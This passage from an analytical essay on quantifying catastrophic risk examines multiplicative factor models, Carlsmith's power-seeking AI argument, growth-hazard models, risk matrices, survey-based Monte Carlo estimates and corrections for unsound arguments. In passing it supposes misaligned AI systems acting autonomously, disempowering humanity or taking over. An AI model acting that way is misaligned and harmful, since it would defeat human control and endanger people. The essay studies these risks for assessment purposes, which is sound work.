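| 2 | 0.5% | 3% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 3% | 3.25% |
| Factor reduced to zero | 0% | 3% | 3% |

If a share *s* of the total risk passes through a factor, halving the factor reduces the total by *s*/2. Here *s* is 40%, so the total falls by 20%. Cutting the other route, which carries the remaining 60%, by a third would reduce the total by the same amount, so an analyst who has never estimated the risk from that route can't tell which option deserves funding.

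Carlsmith's six premises for power-seeking AI multiply to 5.1%, and he adds one or two percentage points for scenarios they leave out. If research halved his probability for alignment difficulty without affecting those other scenarios, the total would fall from between 6.1% and 7.1% to between 3.6% and 4.6%, a reduction of 36% to 42%. A measure that halved the probability of disempowerment could reduce the total further, because he thinks nearly all the other scenarios must also include disempowerment. If the measure worked equally well in every scenario, the total would halve.

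This is a reason to look for factors that many routes to catastrophe share. Resilience is a plausible one, since food stores could help survivors of a nuclear winter or an asteroid strike. But food stores are a shared factor only across the disasters in which they help, and they won't stop an AI system that is deliberately hunting for survivors.

### The problem with zeros

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other properties of an AI system into one score for every kind of catastrophe. If any factor were zero, the score would be zero, and they think this needs to be justified for each route to catastrophe. A system that only answers questions has little autonomy and may have no direct access to other computers, but a person could still use its answers to do harm. The effects of a single action can also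 continue after the system has stopped running.

They instead propose a separate score for each of four routes.

| Route | What the score depends on |
|---|---|
| A misaligned system acts on its own | Capability, autonomy, external access, persistence, strategic competence, degree of misalignment, weakness of safeguards |
| People misuse a system | Capability, external access, severity of misuse, weakness of safeguards |
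| An organisation fails | Capability, external access, the organisation's vulnerability, weakness of safeguards |
| Competition drives unsafe deployment | Capability, external access, competitive pressure, weakness of safeguards |

Autonomy appears only in the first row, so a system without it can still score highly for misuse. The paper gives no method for calculating any of the four scores or for combining them. It warns that the routes overlap, because competition may weaken safeguards and misuse may involve autonomous systems.

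The objection applies only to a universal product. If a route can't happen without some condition, and that condition is impossible, the route's probability should be zero, as the chain rule requires. A zero rating is weaker evidence, because it may mean only that the system is at the bottom of the rating scale. A test can also produce a zero by chance. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time will fail every attempt in about 1 in 13 tests of 50 attempts each, and an analyst who enters the observed rate of zero into the product will conclude that there is no risk.

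Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate another way to combine factors with a sigmoid, a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With two factors, z₁ and z₂, their formula becomes

score = σ(b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + b₁₂z₁z₂), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The last term lets the factors interact, so the effect of one can depend on the level of the other. The score is never zero, even when both factors are zero. This removes the original problem but introduces the reverse one, since an impossible outcome still gets a positive score. According to the paper, anyone who wants to rule out an outcome has to do so explicitly.

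What the formula implies depends on the coefficients b, which Sienicki and Sienicki don't calibrate. In the next table, z₁ is capability and z₂ is access. The coefficients are invented, with b₁ = b₂ = 2 and b₁₂ = 4, and only b₀ differs between the columns.

| All figures invented | Score if b₀ = −6 | Score if b₀ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability 0, access 0 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| Capability 1, access 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
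| Capability 1, access 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Capability 1, access 1 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

For a fully capable system, halving access from 1 to 0.5 reduces the score by 69% in the first column and by less than 5% in the second. If the score were a product of the factors, it would fall by 50%. A policymaker deciding whether restricting access is worthwhile therefore needs evidence about the coefficients, and replacing the product with a sigmoid doesn't provide any.

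The paper keeps its scores apart from its probabilities, for which it gives an identity:

P(existential outcome) = p × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

Here p is the probability of a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome if that catastrophe happens. The last term covers cases without an acute disaster, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control over institutions. The identity holds whenever all the terms share the same definitions and time period.

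With invented values of 4% for p, 75% for Q and 2% for the last term, the total is 1% + 2% = 3%. Halving p lowers it to 2.5%, a reduction of only one sixth.

Even that assumes Q stays the same, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it may not. The 4% in the example consists of a 3% chance of a catastrophe that humanity would recover from and a 1% chance of one that it wouldn't. Suppose better emergency planning prevents two thirds of the recoverable catastrophes and none of the others. The chance of catastrophe halves to 2%, but Q falls from 75% to 50%, and the existential risk is still 3%. Someone using Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula could make the same mistake by halving c without checking whether e has risen.

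### Hazard rates and exponents

Risk can respond to a factor more or less than proportionally. Suppose a regional war makes international cooperation harder and raises each of the three failure probabilities in p = c × g × e by 20%. The risk of extinction then rises by 73%, because 1.2³ ≈ 1.73. If all three probabilities are proportional to the same factor, the risk is proportional to the cube of that factor.

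Economists often represent such relationships with a power law, in which risk is proportional to a factor raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 gives ordinary proportionality. Halving the factor reduces the risk by 75% if the exponent is 2, and by about 29% if it is ½.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use power laws to ask whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely. They work with a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time for a civilisation that has survived so far. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of survival is exp(−X).

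Halving the hazard rate doesn't always halve the probability of catastrophe. At 0.1% a year for a century, the probability is 9.5%, and halving the rate reduces it to 4.9%. At 3% a year, halving the rate only reduces the probability from 95% to 78%, because even at 1.5% a year, a century is long enough that a catastrophe is likely.

Their main hazard rate is

δ = k × Aᵅ × xᵝ

where k is a constant and A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society can consume. The policy variable x is the fraction of that maximum that society actually consumes, after giving up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology therefore doubles the hazard rate, while halving x divides it by four. If technology doubles and society keeps consuming the same amount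 as before, x halves and the hazard rate falls by half overall.

In this model, society can become safer without becoming poorer if the exponent β is greater than the exponent α. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α and derive a path on which the hazard rate first rises with technology and later falls, because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate falls fast enough to make lasting survival possible only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as people get richer.

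With the paper's chosen values, today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year and the probability of survival from now on is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that probability by about 0.7 percentage points. In the long run, the hazard rate falls by about 0.4% a year, but it would fall by only about 0.12% a year if β were 1.2 instead of 2. Nobody has measured either exponent for existential catastrophe, and the paper says they were chosen partly "for clarity in illustration".

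An earlier model by Aschenbrenner made the hazard rate proportional to a power of consumption divided by a power of safety production. *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the equation a "vast simplification" and finds the model's conclusions not very robust. Another problem is that the equation implies an infinite hazard rate for a society that produces no safety.

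Some of the 2024 paper's results don't depend on particular exponents. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, faster progress lowers cumulative risk because society spends less time at each level. For example, a dangerous stage with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds about 5% to cumulative risk if it lasts 50 years, but only about 2.5% if it lasts 25. This holds whatever the relationship between technology and danger, as long as faster progress isn't itself dangerous and nothing else that affects safety changes over time independently of technology.

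Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety tools improve over time at a pace that general technological progress can't speed up. If progress is slow, risk declines fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving, but if progress is faster, dangerous technology advances faster than the safety tools and the probability of survival falls to zero. For AI, it therefore matters whether safety research depends mainly on having more advanced systems to study or more years to study them.

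The danger may also come from developing new technologies rather than from having them. To represent this, the paper multiplies the hazard rate by a power of the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the time needed for a given amount of progress, so the effect on cumulative risk depends on the exponent. The figures below assume safety policy stays the same.

| Exponent on the speed of progress | Hazard rate when speed doubles | Time taken | Cumulative risk for the same progress |
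|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halved | Halved |
| ½ | 1.41 times as high | Halved | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Twice as high | Halved | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Halved | Doubled |

If the hazard rate is exactly proportional to the speed of technological development, changing that speed doesn't change the total risk, unless society stops before reaching the dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a 2024 model of AI risk by the economist Charles Jones is essentially of this kind. In that model, slowing AI development without stopping it would only delay the danger.

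Under an ideal safety policy, once society is giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as the exponent is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the simulation's β of 2 and γ of 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. But in the paper's formula, one safety effort can cover several dangerous projects at once. That is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy separately. The paper says its formula overemphasises this saving, and that real policy may be far from ideal.

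In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage from that version, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they add that the safest growth rate may be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, because faster growth then increases the risk from development. People who want to speed up and people who want to slow down therefore disagree partly about the exponent that relates danger to the rate of experimentation, and neither paper has data on its value.

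### Ratings that only give an order

Saying that risk is proportional to a factor makes sense only if "half as much" of the factor has a definite meaning. It does for deaths, dollars or attempts per year, which are measured on ratio scales, meaning scales with a true zero. An ordinal scale only ranks things. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), a 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

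The labels on an ordinal scale are arbitrary as long as they keep the order, so a conclusion that changes with the labels isn't supported by the ratings. If one risk is rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and another is rated 3 and 2, their products are 5 and 6. Relabelling the five levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 changes the products to 16 and 8, which reverses the ranking.

| Labels for the five levels | Product for the rare, severe risk | Product for the likelier, milder risk | Which ranks higher |
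|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | The likelier, milder risk |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 | The rare, severe risk |

A change of units on a ratio scale can't reorder the products. Converting every loss from dollars to cents, for example, multiplies every product by 100.

The second set of labels is often closer to the truth, because many scales use levels that grow by multiples. If each level is twice the one before, multiplying the real quantities is equivalent to adding their ratings. The rare, severe risk scores 1 + 5 = 6 and the other scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the rare, severe risk ranks higher, as in the second row. Multiplying the original ratings gives 5 and 6, which wrongly ranks the other risk higher.

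Engineers have long multiplied ratings in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing the ways a product can fail and deciding which to fix first. In its traditional form, a team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three ratings. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different results, ranging from 1 to 1,000.

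The ranking can be seriously wrong. A failure rated 10 for severity and 3 for both occurrence and detection scores 90, while one rated 3 for severity and 6 for both occurrence and detection scores 108. If the first would kill somebody and the second would only annoy them, a team that fixes only failures scoring above 100 will leave the lethal one in place. The formula also treats lowering severity from 10 to 5 as equal in value to lowering detection from 10 to 5, although neither change necessarily halves any real quantity. Sienicki and Sienicki describe their work as a failure-mode analysis but deliberately assign no calibrated scores for occurrence or detectability.

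### Risk matrices and rough sorting

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, usually coloured from green to red. Cox, who also criticised the terrorism formula, examined these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, according to the blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating.

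He also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more likely hazards tend to be less severe. In the invented example below, the matrix has two levels of likelihood, divided at a 50% chance, and two levels of severity, divided at a $50 million loss. A hazard below both boundaries is rated low, and a hazard above just one is rated medium.

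| Hazard (all figures invented) | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $10 million | $7 million | Medium |
| B | 60% | $20 million | $12 million | Medium |
| C | 45% | $35 million | $15.75 million | Low |
| D | 40% | $40 million | $16 million | Low |
| E | 10% | $70 million | $7 million | Medium |

Every hazard rated low has a greater expected loss than every hazard rated medium. A manager who used the matrix to choose between a low and a medium hazard would therefore always be wrong, while one who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

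Likelihood and severity are plausibly negatively correlated across AI risks as a group, since small frauds are common and catastrophes are rare. When the two rise together instead, the ratings usually put hazards in the right order. Cox acknowledges, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, that matrices "can indeed be very useful" in that case.

People also tend to give similar ratings, which makes the problem worse. The same blog post cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a critic of scoring methods, in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If two ratings followed that pattern independently, 56% of risks would have a product of 9, 12 or 16. Changing one rating by a single point could then move a risk past many others in the ranking.

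Practitioners still find matrices helpful. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, says they can produce timely results in a workshop and present complex data clearly, though inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings from them. In a reply to Cox, he objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper defines them poorly. That criticism of the table is fair, since clear definitions reduce disagreement about where a hazard belongs, but the matrix gets the five hazards above wrong even though their figures are exact. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's concern using the case of tainted blood, say that matrices can be useful for promoting discussion and telling high risks from low ones.

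Ordinal ratings do support some rough sorting. If one risk is rated higher than another on likelihood or severity, and no lower on either, it ranks higher under every relabelling that keeps the order. A five-by-five grid has 300 pairs of different cells, and 200 of them can be ranked this way. In the other 100, one risk is likelier and the other is more severe, so ranking them requires a judgment of how much likelier and how much more severe. Cox's figure is much lower partly because a matrix merges its cells into a few colours, and hazards of the same colour can't be compared.

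Large surveys of AI risk use similar scales. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity over the next five years. A financial loss of $1 million to $100 million, for example, counted as "substantial" harm, $100 million to $10 billion as "severe", and more than $100 billion as "catastrophic".

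The study averages its severity ratings rather than multiplying them together, but averaging assumes that each step up the scale is equally large. By the study's own definitions, the steps are far from equal in money. As an invented example, suppose levels 2 to 5 mean losses of $100,000, $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion. A risk that is equally likely to reach level 3 or level 4 has an average rating of 3.5 and an expected loss of about $500 million. A risk that is equally likely to reach level 2 or level 5 has the same average rating but an expected loss of about $50 billion.

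Two risks with the same average severity may have different chances of catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' results. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between AI developers both had an average severity of 3.49 if organisations and governments took no extra precautions, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and the second 16.6%. The 95% intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real. Asking for probabilities at every severity level still let Saeri and colleagues report the chance of catastrophe separately, which they could not have done with a single rating from each expert.

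The study also acknowledges that its scale's money and death thresholds may not match the less tangible ones, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million that counts as catastrophic. Small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below the 10% chance of catastrophe that the study uses for comparison.

The experts also rated vulnerability. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, health care has a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, while sectors that use less AI, such as hotels and restaurants, generally have medians of 2 to 3. A regulator can reasonably look at health care first. But the ratings don't show that a hospital is twice as vulnerable as a hotel, so they don't justify spending twice as much on the hospital.

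## Uncertain factors and the chance that the model is wrong

Even a factor with proper units is rarely known exactly. An analyst can represent her uncertainty with a probability distribution, which gives the values the factor might have and how likely each one is. She then draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible products instead of a single number.

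### Which average to use

Suppose a disaster requires six steps, and an analyst thinks each step's conditional probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 90%. The average for each step is then 50%. The table compares the result when the six probabilities vary independently with the result when they are always equal to each other.

| Summary of the product (all figures invented) | Six independent factors | All six move together |
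|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| Median | about 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Geometric mean | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The geometric mean of *n* values is the *n*th root of their product, so a single tiny value can make it much smaller.

If the factors are independent, the mean is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, the same as if the analyst had entered 50% for every step. But about 70% of the simulated products are below 1.6%, because one low draw can make a product five times smaller than a draw of 50% would, while the highest possible draw less than doubles it. A few large products raise the mean to 1.6%.

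If the factors move together, their high values coincide and the product reaches 0.9⁶, or 53%, much more often. This covariance raises the mean of the product more than fivefold. The geometric mean stays at 0.7% because it depends only on the average logarithm of each factor. It therefore can't reflect uncertainty that the factors share, such as the possibility that advanced AI is harder to control at every step than people expect.

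The right summary of an uncertain probability of a single disaster is the arithmetic mean. If 1,000 people each independently faced a risk that was equally likely to be 1% or 49%, about 250 of them would suffer the loss, which matches the arithmetic mean of 25%. The geometric mean is 7%, and an insurer who based premiums on it would collect far too little to cover the claims.

### The empty galaxy

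Replacing single values for the factors with probability distributions does change the answers to some questions. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, ranging from the rate of star formation to how long a civilisation stays detectable. Many published estimates are large, which makes it puzzling that nobody has found any sign of such a civilisation.

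"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simplified example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing the factors at random instead left 21.45% of the simulated galaxies empty.

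The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations. But in the simulation, some galaxies have thousands and many have almost no chance of even one, so the average is a poor guide to how often a galaxy is empty.

Sandberg and colleagues collected published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation, then repeatedly picked one estimate per factor at random and multiplied them. The results had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% were below one. They also argued that the scientific uncertainty is wider than these estimates suggest, since the rate at which life begins could plausibly vary over 200 orders of magnitude.

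### "Dissolving" AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by a health economist who posts as Froolow, applies the same method to Carlsmith's argument. Froolow entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted arguments that could change its views on AI. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI if somebody builds AGI, and it said that an estimate of 3%, for example, would greatly change its plans.

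Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions were conditional on somebody building AGI, so they omitted Carlsmith's timelines premise. They also had no 2070 deadline and included an extra step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately order an AI system to cause.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones hold | All respondents | Experts |
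|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
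| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the overall risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which took the answer to every question from a randomly chosen respondent. The headline estimate was 1.6%. About half of the simulated products were below 3%, and about one in 20 were at least 50%. Froolow concludes that the risk is probably below 3%, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether it is low or high.

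Most of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changing the type of average, not from doubt about the factors. The 18.7% is the product of averages that Froolow calculated using the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When a reader asked, Froolow multiplied the ordinary averages and got 9.74%. The mean of the simulated products was about 9.65%, so the random draws barely changed the mean. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds for the simulated products.

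Another reader noticed that 1.6% can't be the overall probability of catastrophe if the simulated distribution is right. In the simulations, there was a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%, and those cases alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability. Froolow thought there was a reasonable case for either average, but considered the choice less important than the distribution.

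### When the distribution matters

Froolow defended the emphasis on distributions with the example of a house that may have faulty wiring. If the owner finds out who did the wiring, she can learn whether the risk of fire is high or low and act accordingly.

In an invented version, the chance of a fire is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, for an average of 10%. A fire would cost $300,000, and $20,000 of rewiring would reduce the chance to 1%. Without an inspection, the owner should rewire, for an expected gain of $7,000. With an inspection, she rewires only if the chance turns out to be 19%, and her expected gain is $17,000. The inspection is therefore worth up to $10,000, but it would be worth nothing if every house had a 10% chance of fire.

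This supports Froolow's advice to investigate whether the risk is high or low, but the survey may not reveal how likely each case is. Two people might both answer 50%, one because she thinks the outcome is a matter of chance and the other because he thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the method treats these answers identically. The spread in its results measures how much people disagree, not how much the danger varies between the worlds they consider possible.

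### Objections to the survey method

Drawing each answer from a different person also removes any one respondent's general optimism or pessimism from the result. If one respondent says 10% for all six steps and another says 90%, their products are one in a million and 53%, which average 27%. Picking each step's answer at random from the two instead gives an average product of only 1.6%, which is far from either person's own estimate.

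Froolow's survey shows a smaller version of the same effect.

| How the answers are combined | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer from a random respondent | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's six answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together gives a mean of 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%, so the survey gives the fund little reason to lower its estimate. Missing answers account for some of the difference between the rows. Froolow agreed that correlation was the strongest objection to the method, but found few strong correlations between the answers. Given how uncertain everything else was, Froolow thought the effect was too small to invalidate the method.

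Critics also suspected that some respondents had made the mistakes behind the multi-stage fallacy, such as giving middling probabilities or not assuming that the earlier steps had happened. Random draws then combine one person's mistakes with other people's answers. Froolow had already acknowledged that some survey questions were ambiguous and that respondents interpreted the survey's conditions differently.

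A single very low answer can also make the whole product very low. If someone gives 1% for one step, every simulation that picks that answer has a product of at most 1%, whatever the other five answers are. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one probability below 10%. In reply to a commenter, Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Froolow called this an important limitation, though low-risk results were still common. The size of the increase shows that the estimate depends heavily on a few people's answers.

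The model's conjunctive form also matters. If survival required six independent steps, each with a probability spread evenly between 10% and 90%, the median chance of disaster would be 99.3%. Wider uncertainty about each step would then raise the median risk, whereas in Carlsmith's model it lowers it. Critics therefore wanted Froolow to average over several models, including disjunctive ones.

Froolow replied that Carlsmith's was the only suitable model with published probabilities, and that people who preferred a disjunctive model should write one down. Merging some steps to leave four made very low results less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. This is useful evidence about the number of steps, but doesn't answer the objection, because the shorter model is still conjunctive. Froolow agreed that uncertainty about the model's structure needed a separate study, and narrowed the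 claim to one kind of AI catastrophe.

An interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built with the modelling software Analytica, treats disagreement in a similar way, fitting a smooth distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise and drawing from the six distributions independently. Users can also choose which reviewers to include and how much weight to give them. When its builders started from Carlsmith's own values and widened the uncertainty around each one, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. They concluded that the risk only appeared to fall, because the probability of a catastrophe is a mean. They contrasted this with the Drake equation, where the question of whether the galaxy is empty concerns the low end of a distribution.

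### The chance that the argument is unsound

Every draw in a simulation uses the same formula, so if the formula leaves out a route to disaster, thousands of draws will leave it out too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper that the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010, offer a way to account for this. They point out that a calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe, the overall probability is

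P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. You think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is unsound, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the overall chance of catastrophe, and the case where it is unsound adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and calculating that figure to more decimal places would make almost no difference.

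Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong can raise or lower an estimate of the probability of disaster. It will usually raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher, and usually lower an estimate close to certainty. For middling probabilities, a small chance of error has little effect.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an example from particle physics. At an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument for such a figure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the total probability of disaster could stay that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁷. Ord and colleagues concluded that the risks from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, were larger than the official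 estimates.

A prediction of low risk can still be informative when the assumptions behind it are much more uncertain. If you put the risk at one in a thousand before reading the report in the example above, its argument should lower your estimate to about one in a million, though it can't lower it to one in a billion. Another physicist quoted in the same article on judicial review, Lisa Randall, goes too far when she writes, in a different context, that such a prediction is "meaningless."

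### Whether anyone can estimate the second term

The chance that an argument is unsound is the easier part to estimate. Ord and colleagues start with retractions of medical papers. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. As evidence of errors in simple calculations, they cite hospital studies that found dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though lives were at stake.

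These rates show that a one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not absurdly high, but they cover mistakes of very different importance. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. A rounding error will rarely turn a risk of one in a billion into one in a thousand. An analyst who counts every slip as a flaw must therefore use a much lower probability of catastrophe given a flaw than one who counts only mistakes that undermine the conclusion.

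To make the problem more manageable, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid, the theory might be Newton's account of gravity, the model would include the asteroid's position and speed, and the calculations would work out its path. The theory and model don't have to be perfectly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. The chance that everything is in order is then

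P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

The last factor is based on the assumption that calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds of error. This is convenient but questionable, because a rushed team may both choose a poor model and make arithmetic mistakes.

The chance of catastrophe given an unsound argument is much harder to estimate, and the overall probability can depend almost entirely on it. Throughout the table, the calculated probability is one in a billion and the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand.

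| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound (invented) | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Other evidence can sometimes narrow this range. Someone who distrusts a calculation about asteroids can still look at how often large ones have struck the Earth. She can also work backwards from the highest total risk she would accept. If that is one in 100 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of error is tolerable as long as the chance of catastrophe given an error is below about 1 in 110,000. She may be able to judge whether it is below that level without choosing an exact value.

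A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose that each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, that either one, if sound, would establish a risk of one in a billion, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if both are unsound. If their flaws are independent, the total risk falls from about one in a million with one argument to about one in 500 million with two. But if there is a one-in-10,000 chance that both rely on the same false assumption, the total risk is about one in 10 million.

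For AI, estimating the second term often means answering the original question again. If Carlsmith's argument were unsound, there would be no record of past takeovers by advanced AI from which to estimate the risk. People would have to rely on whatever they believed about AI without his argument, and they disagree widely about that. The chance of a flaw is also probably much higher than one in a thousand, so it can matter even for a middling estimate. Suppose, with an invented number, that the argument has a 30% chance of being unsound. Carlsmith's 5% estimate then rises to 9.5% if the risk would be 20% with the argument unsound, but falls to 3.8% if it would be 1%.

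Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong has a much larger effect on the lowest estimates. David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is about one in five million. If he had a 1% chance of being badly wrong about the premises, and the risk in that case were Carlsmith's 5%, the total would be about 0.05%, or 2,500 times his figure. This correction is appropriate only if he assumed that his reasoning was sound when he made the estimate. If he had already allowed for being wrong, the correction would count the same doubt twice.

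## What validating a risk model requires, and how older models fared

How much to allow for flaws in a model depends on which tests it has passed. Validation means checking, with evidence that nobody used to build the model, whether it is accurate enough for a stated use. A model of a chemical plant might be accurate enough for choosing which valve to replace first but not for deciding how close to the plant people can live.

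People who say that a model is valid may have any of five checks in mind.

| Check | What passing shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic and structure are sound | The result follows from the inputs | The inputs, or a missing route to disaster |
| Different assessors get similar answers | The result doesn't depend much on who did the work | The assessors may share a mistake |
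| Individual factors match data | The inputs were right where the data came from | Conditions elsewhere, and how the factors combine |
| Intermediate predictions come true | The model gets part of the sequence right in practice | The later steps |
| The final frequency matches the record | The total was about right in the past | The individual factors, and what happens when one changes |

Carlsmith's six-premise argument passes the arithmetic check, apart from a small inconsistency between his long and short versions. It does badly on agreement between reviewers, whose probabilities for the premises multiplied to results from 0.00002% to 69%. Factors that match data in one setting may fail in another, which is why Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call for validated ways to get from laboratory tests of AI models to real-world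 risk.

A model that predicts the correct final frequency may still have the wrong factors, because different factors can give the same product. Suppose two analysts agree that a company has a 4% chance of suffering a successful attack this year. One assumes a 10% chance of an attempt and a 40% chance that an attempt succeeds. The other assumes 20% for both.

0.1 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Records of successful attacks at thousands of similar companies could fit both models perfectly. But if a new AI tool gives every attempt a 60% chance of success, the first model predicts a 6% risk and the second predicts 12%. To find out which is right, somebody has to count the failed attempts as well.

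### How much a quiet record shows

For the worst disasters, the record usually contains no events at all. Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so long a quiet spell would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

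The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with an annual probability of up to about 3/80, or 3.75%. The true figure may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. Supporting an upper bound of one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without nuclear use in war.

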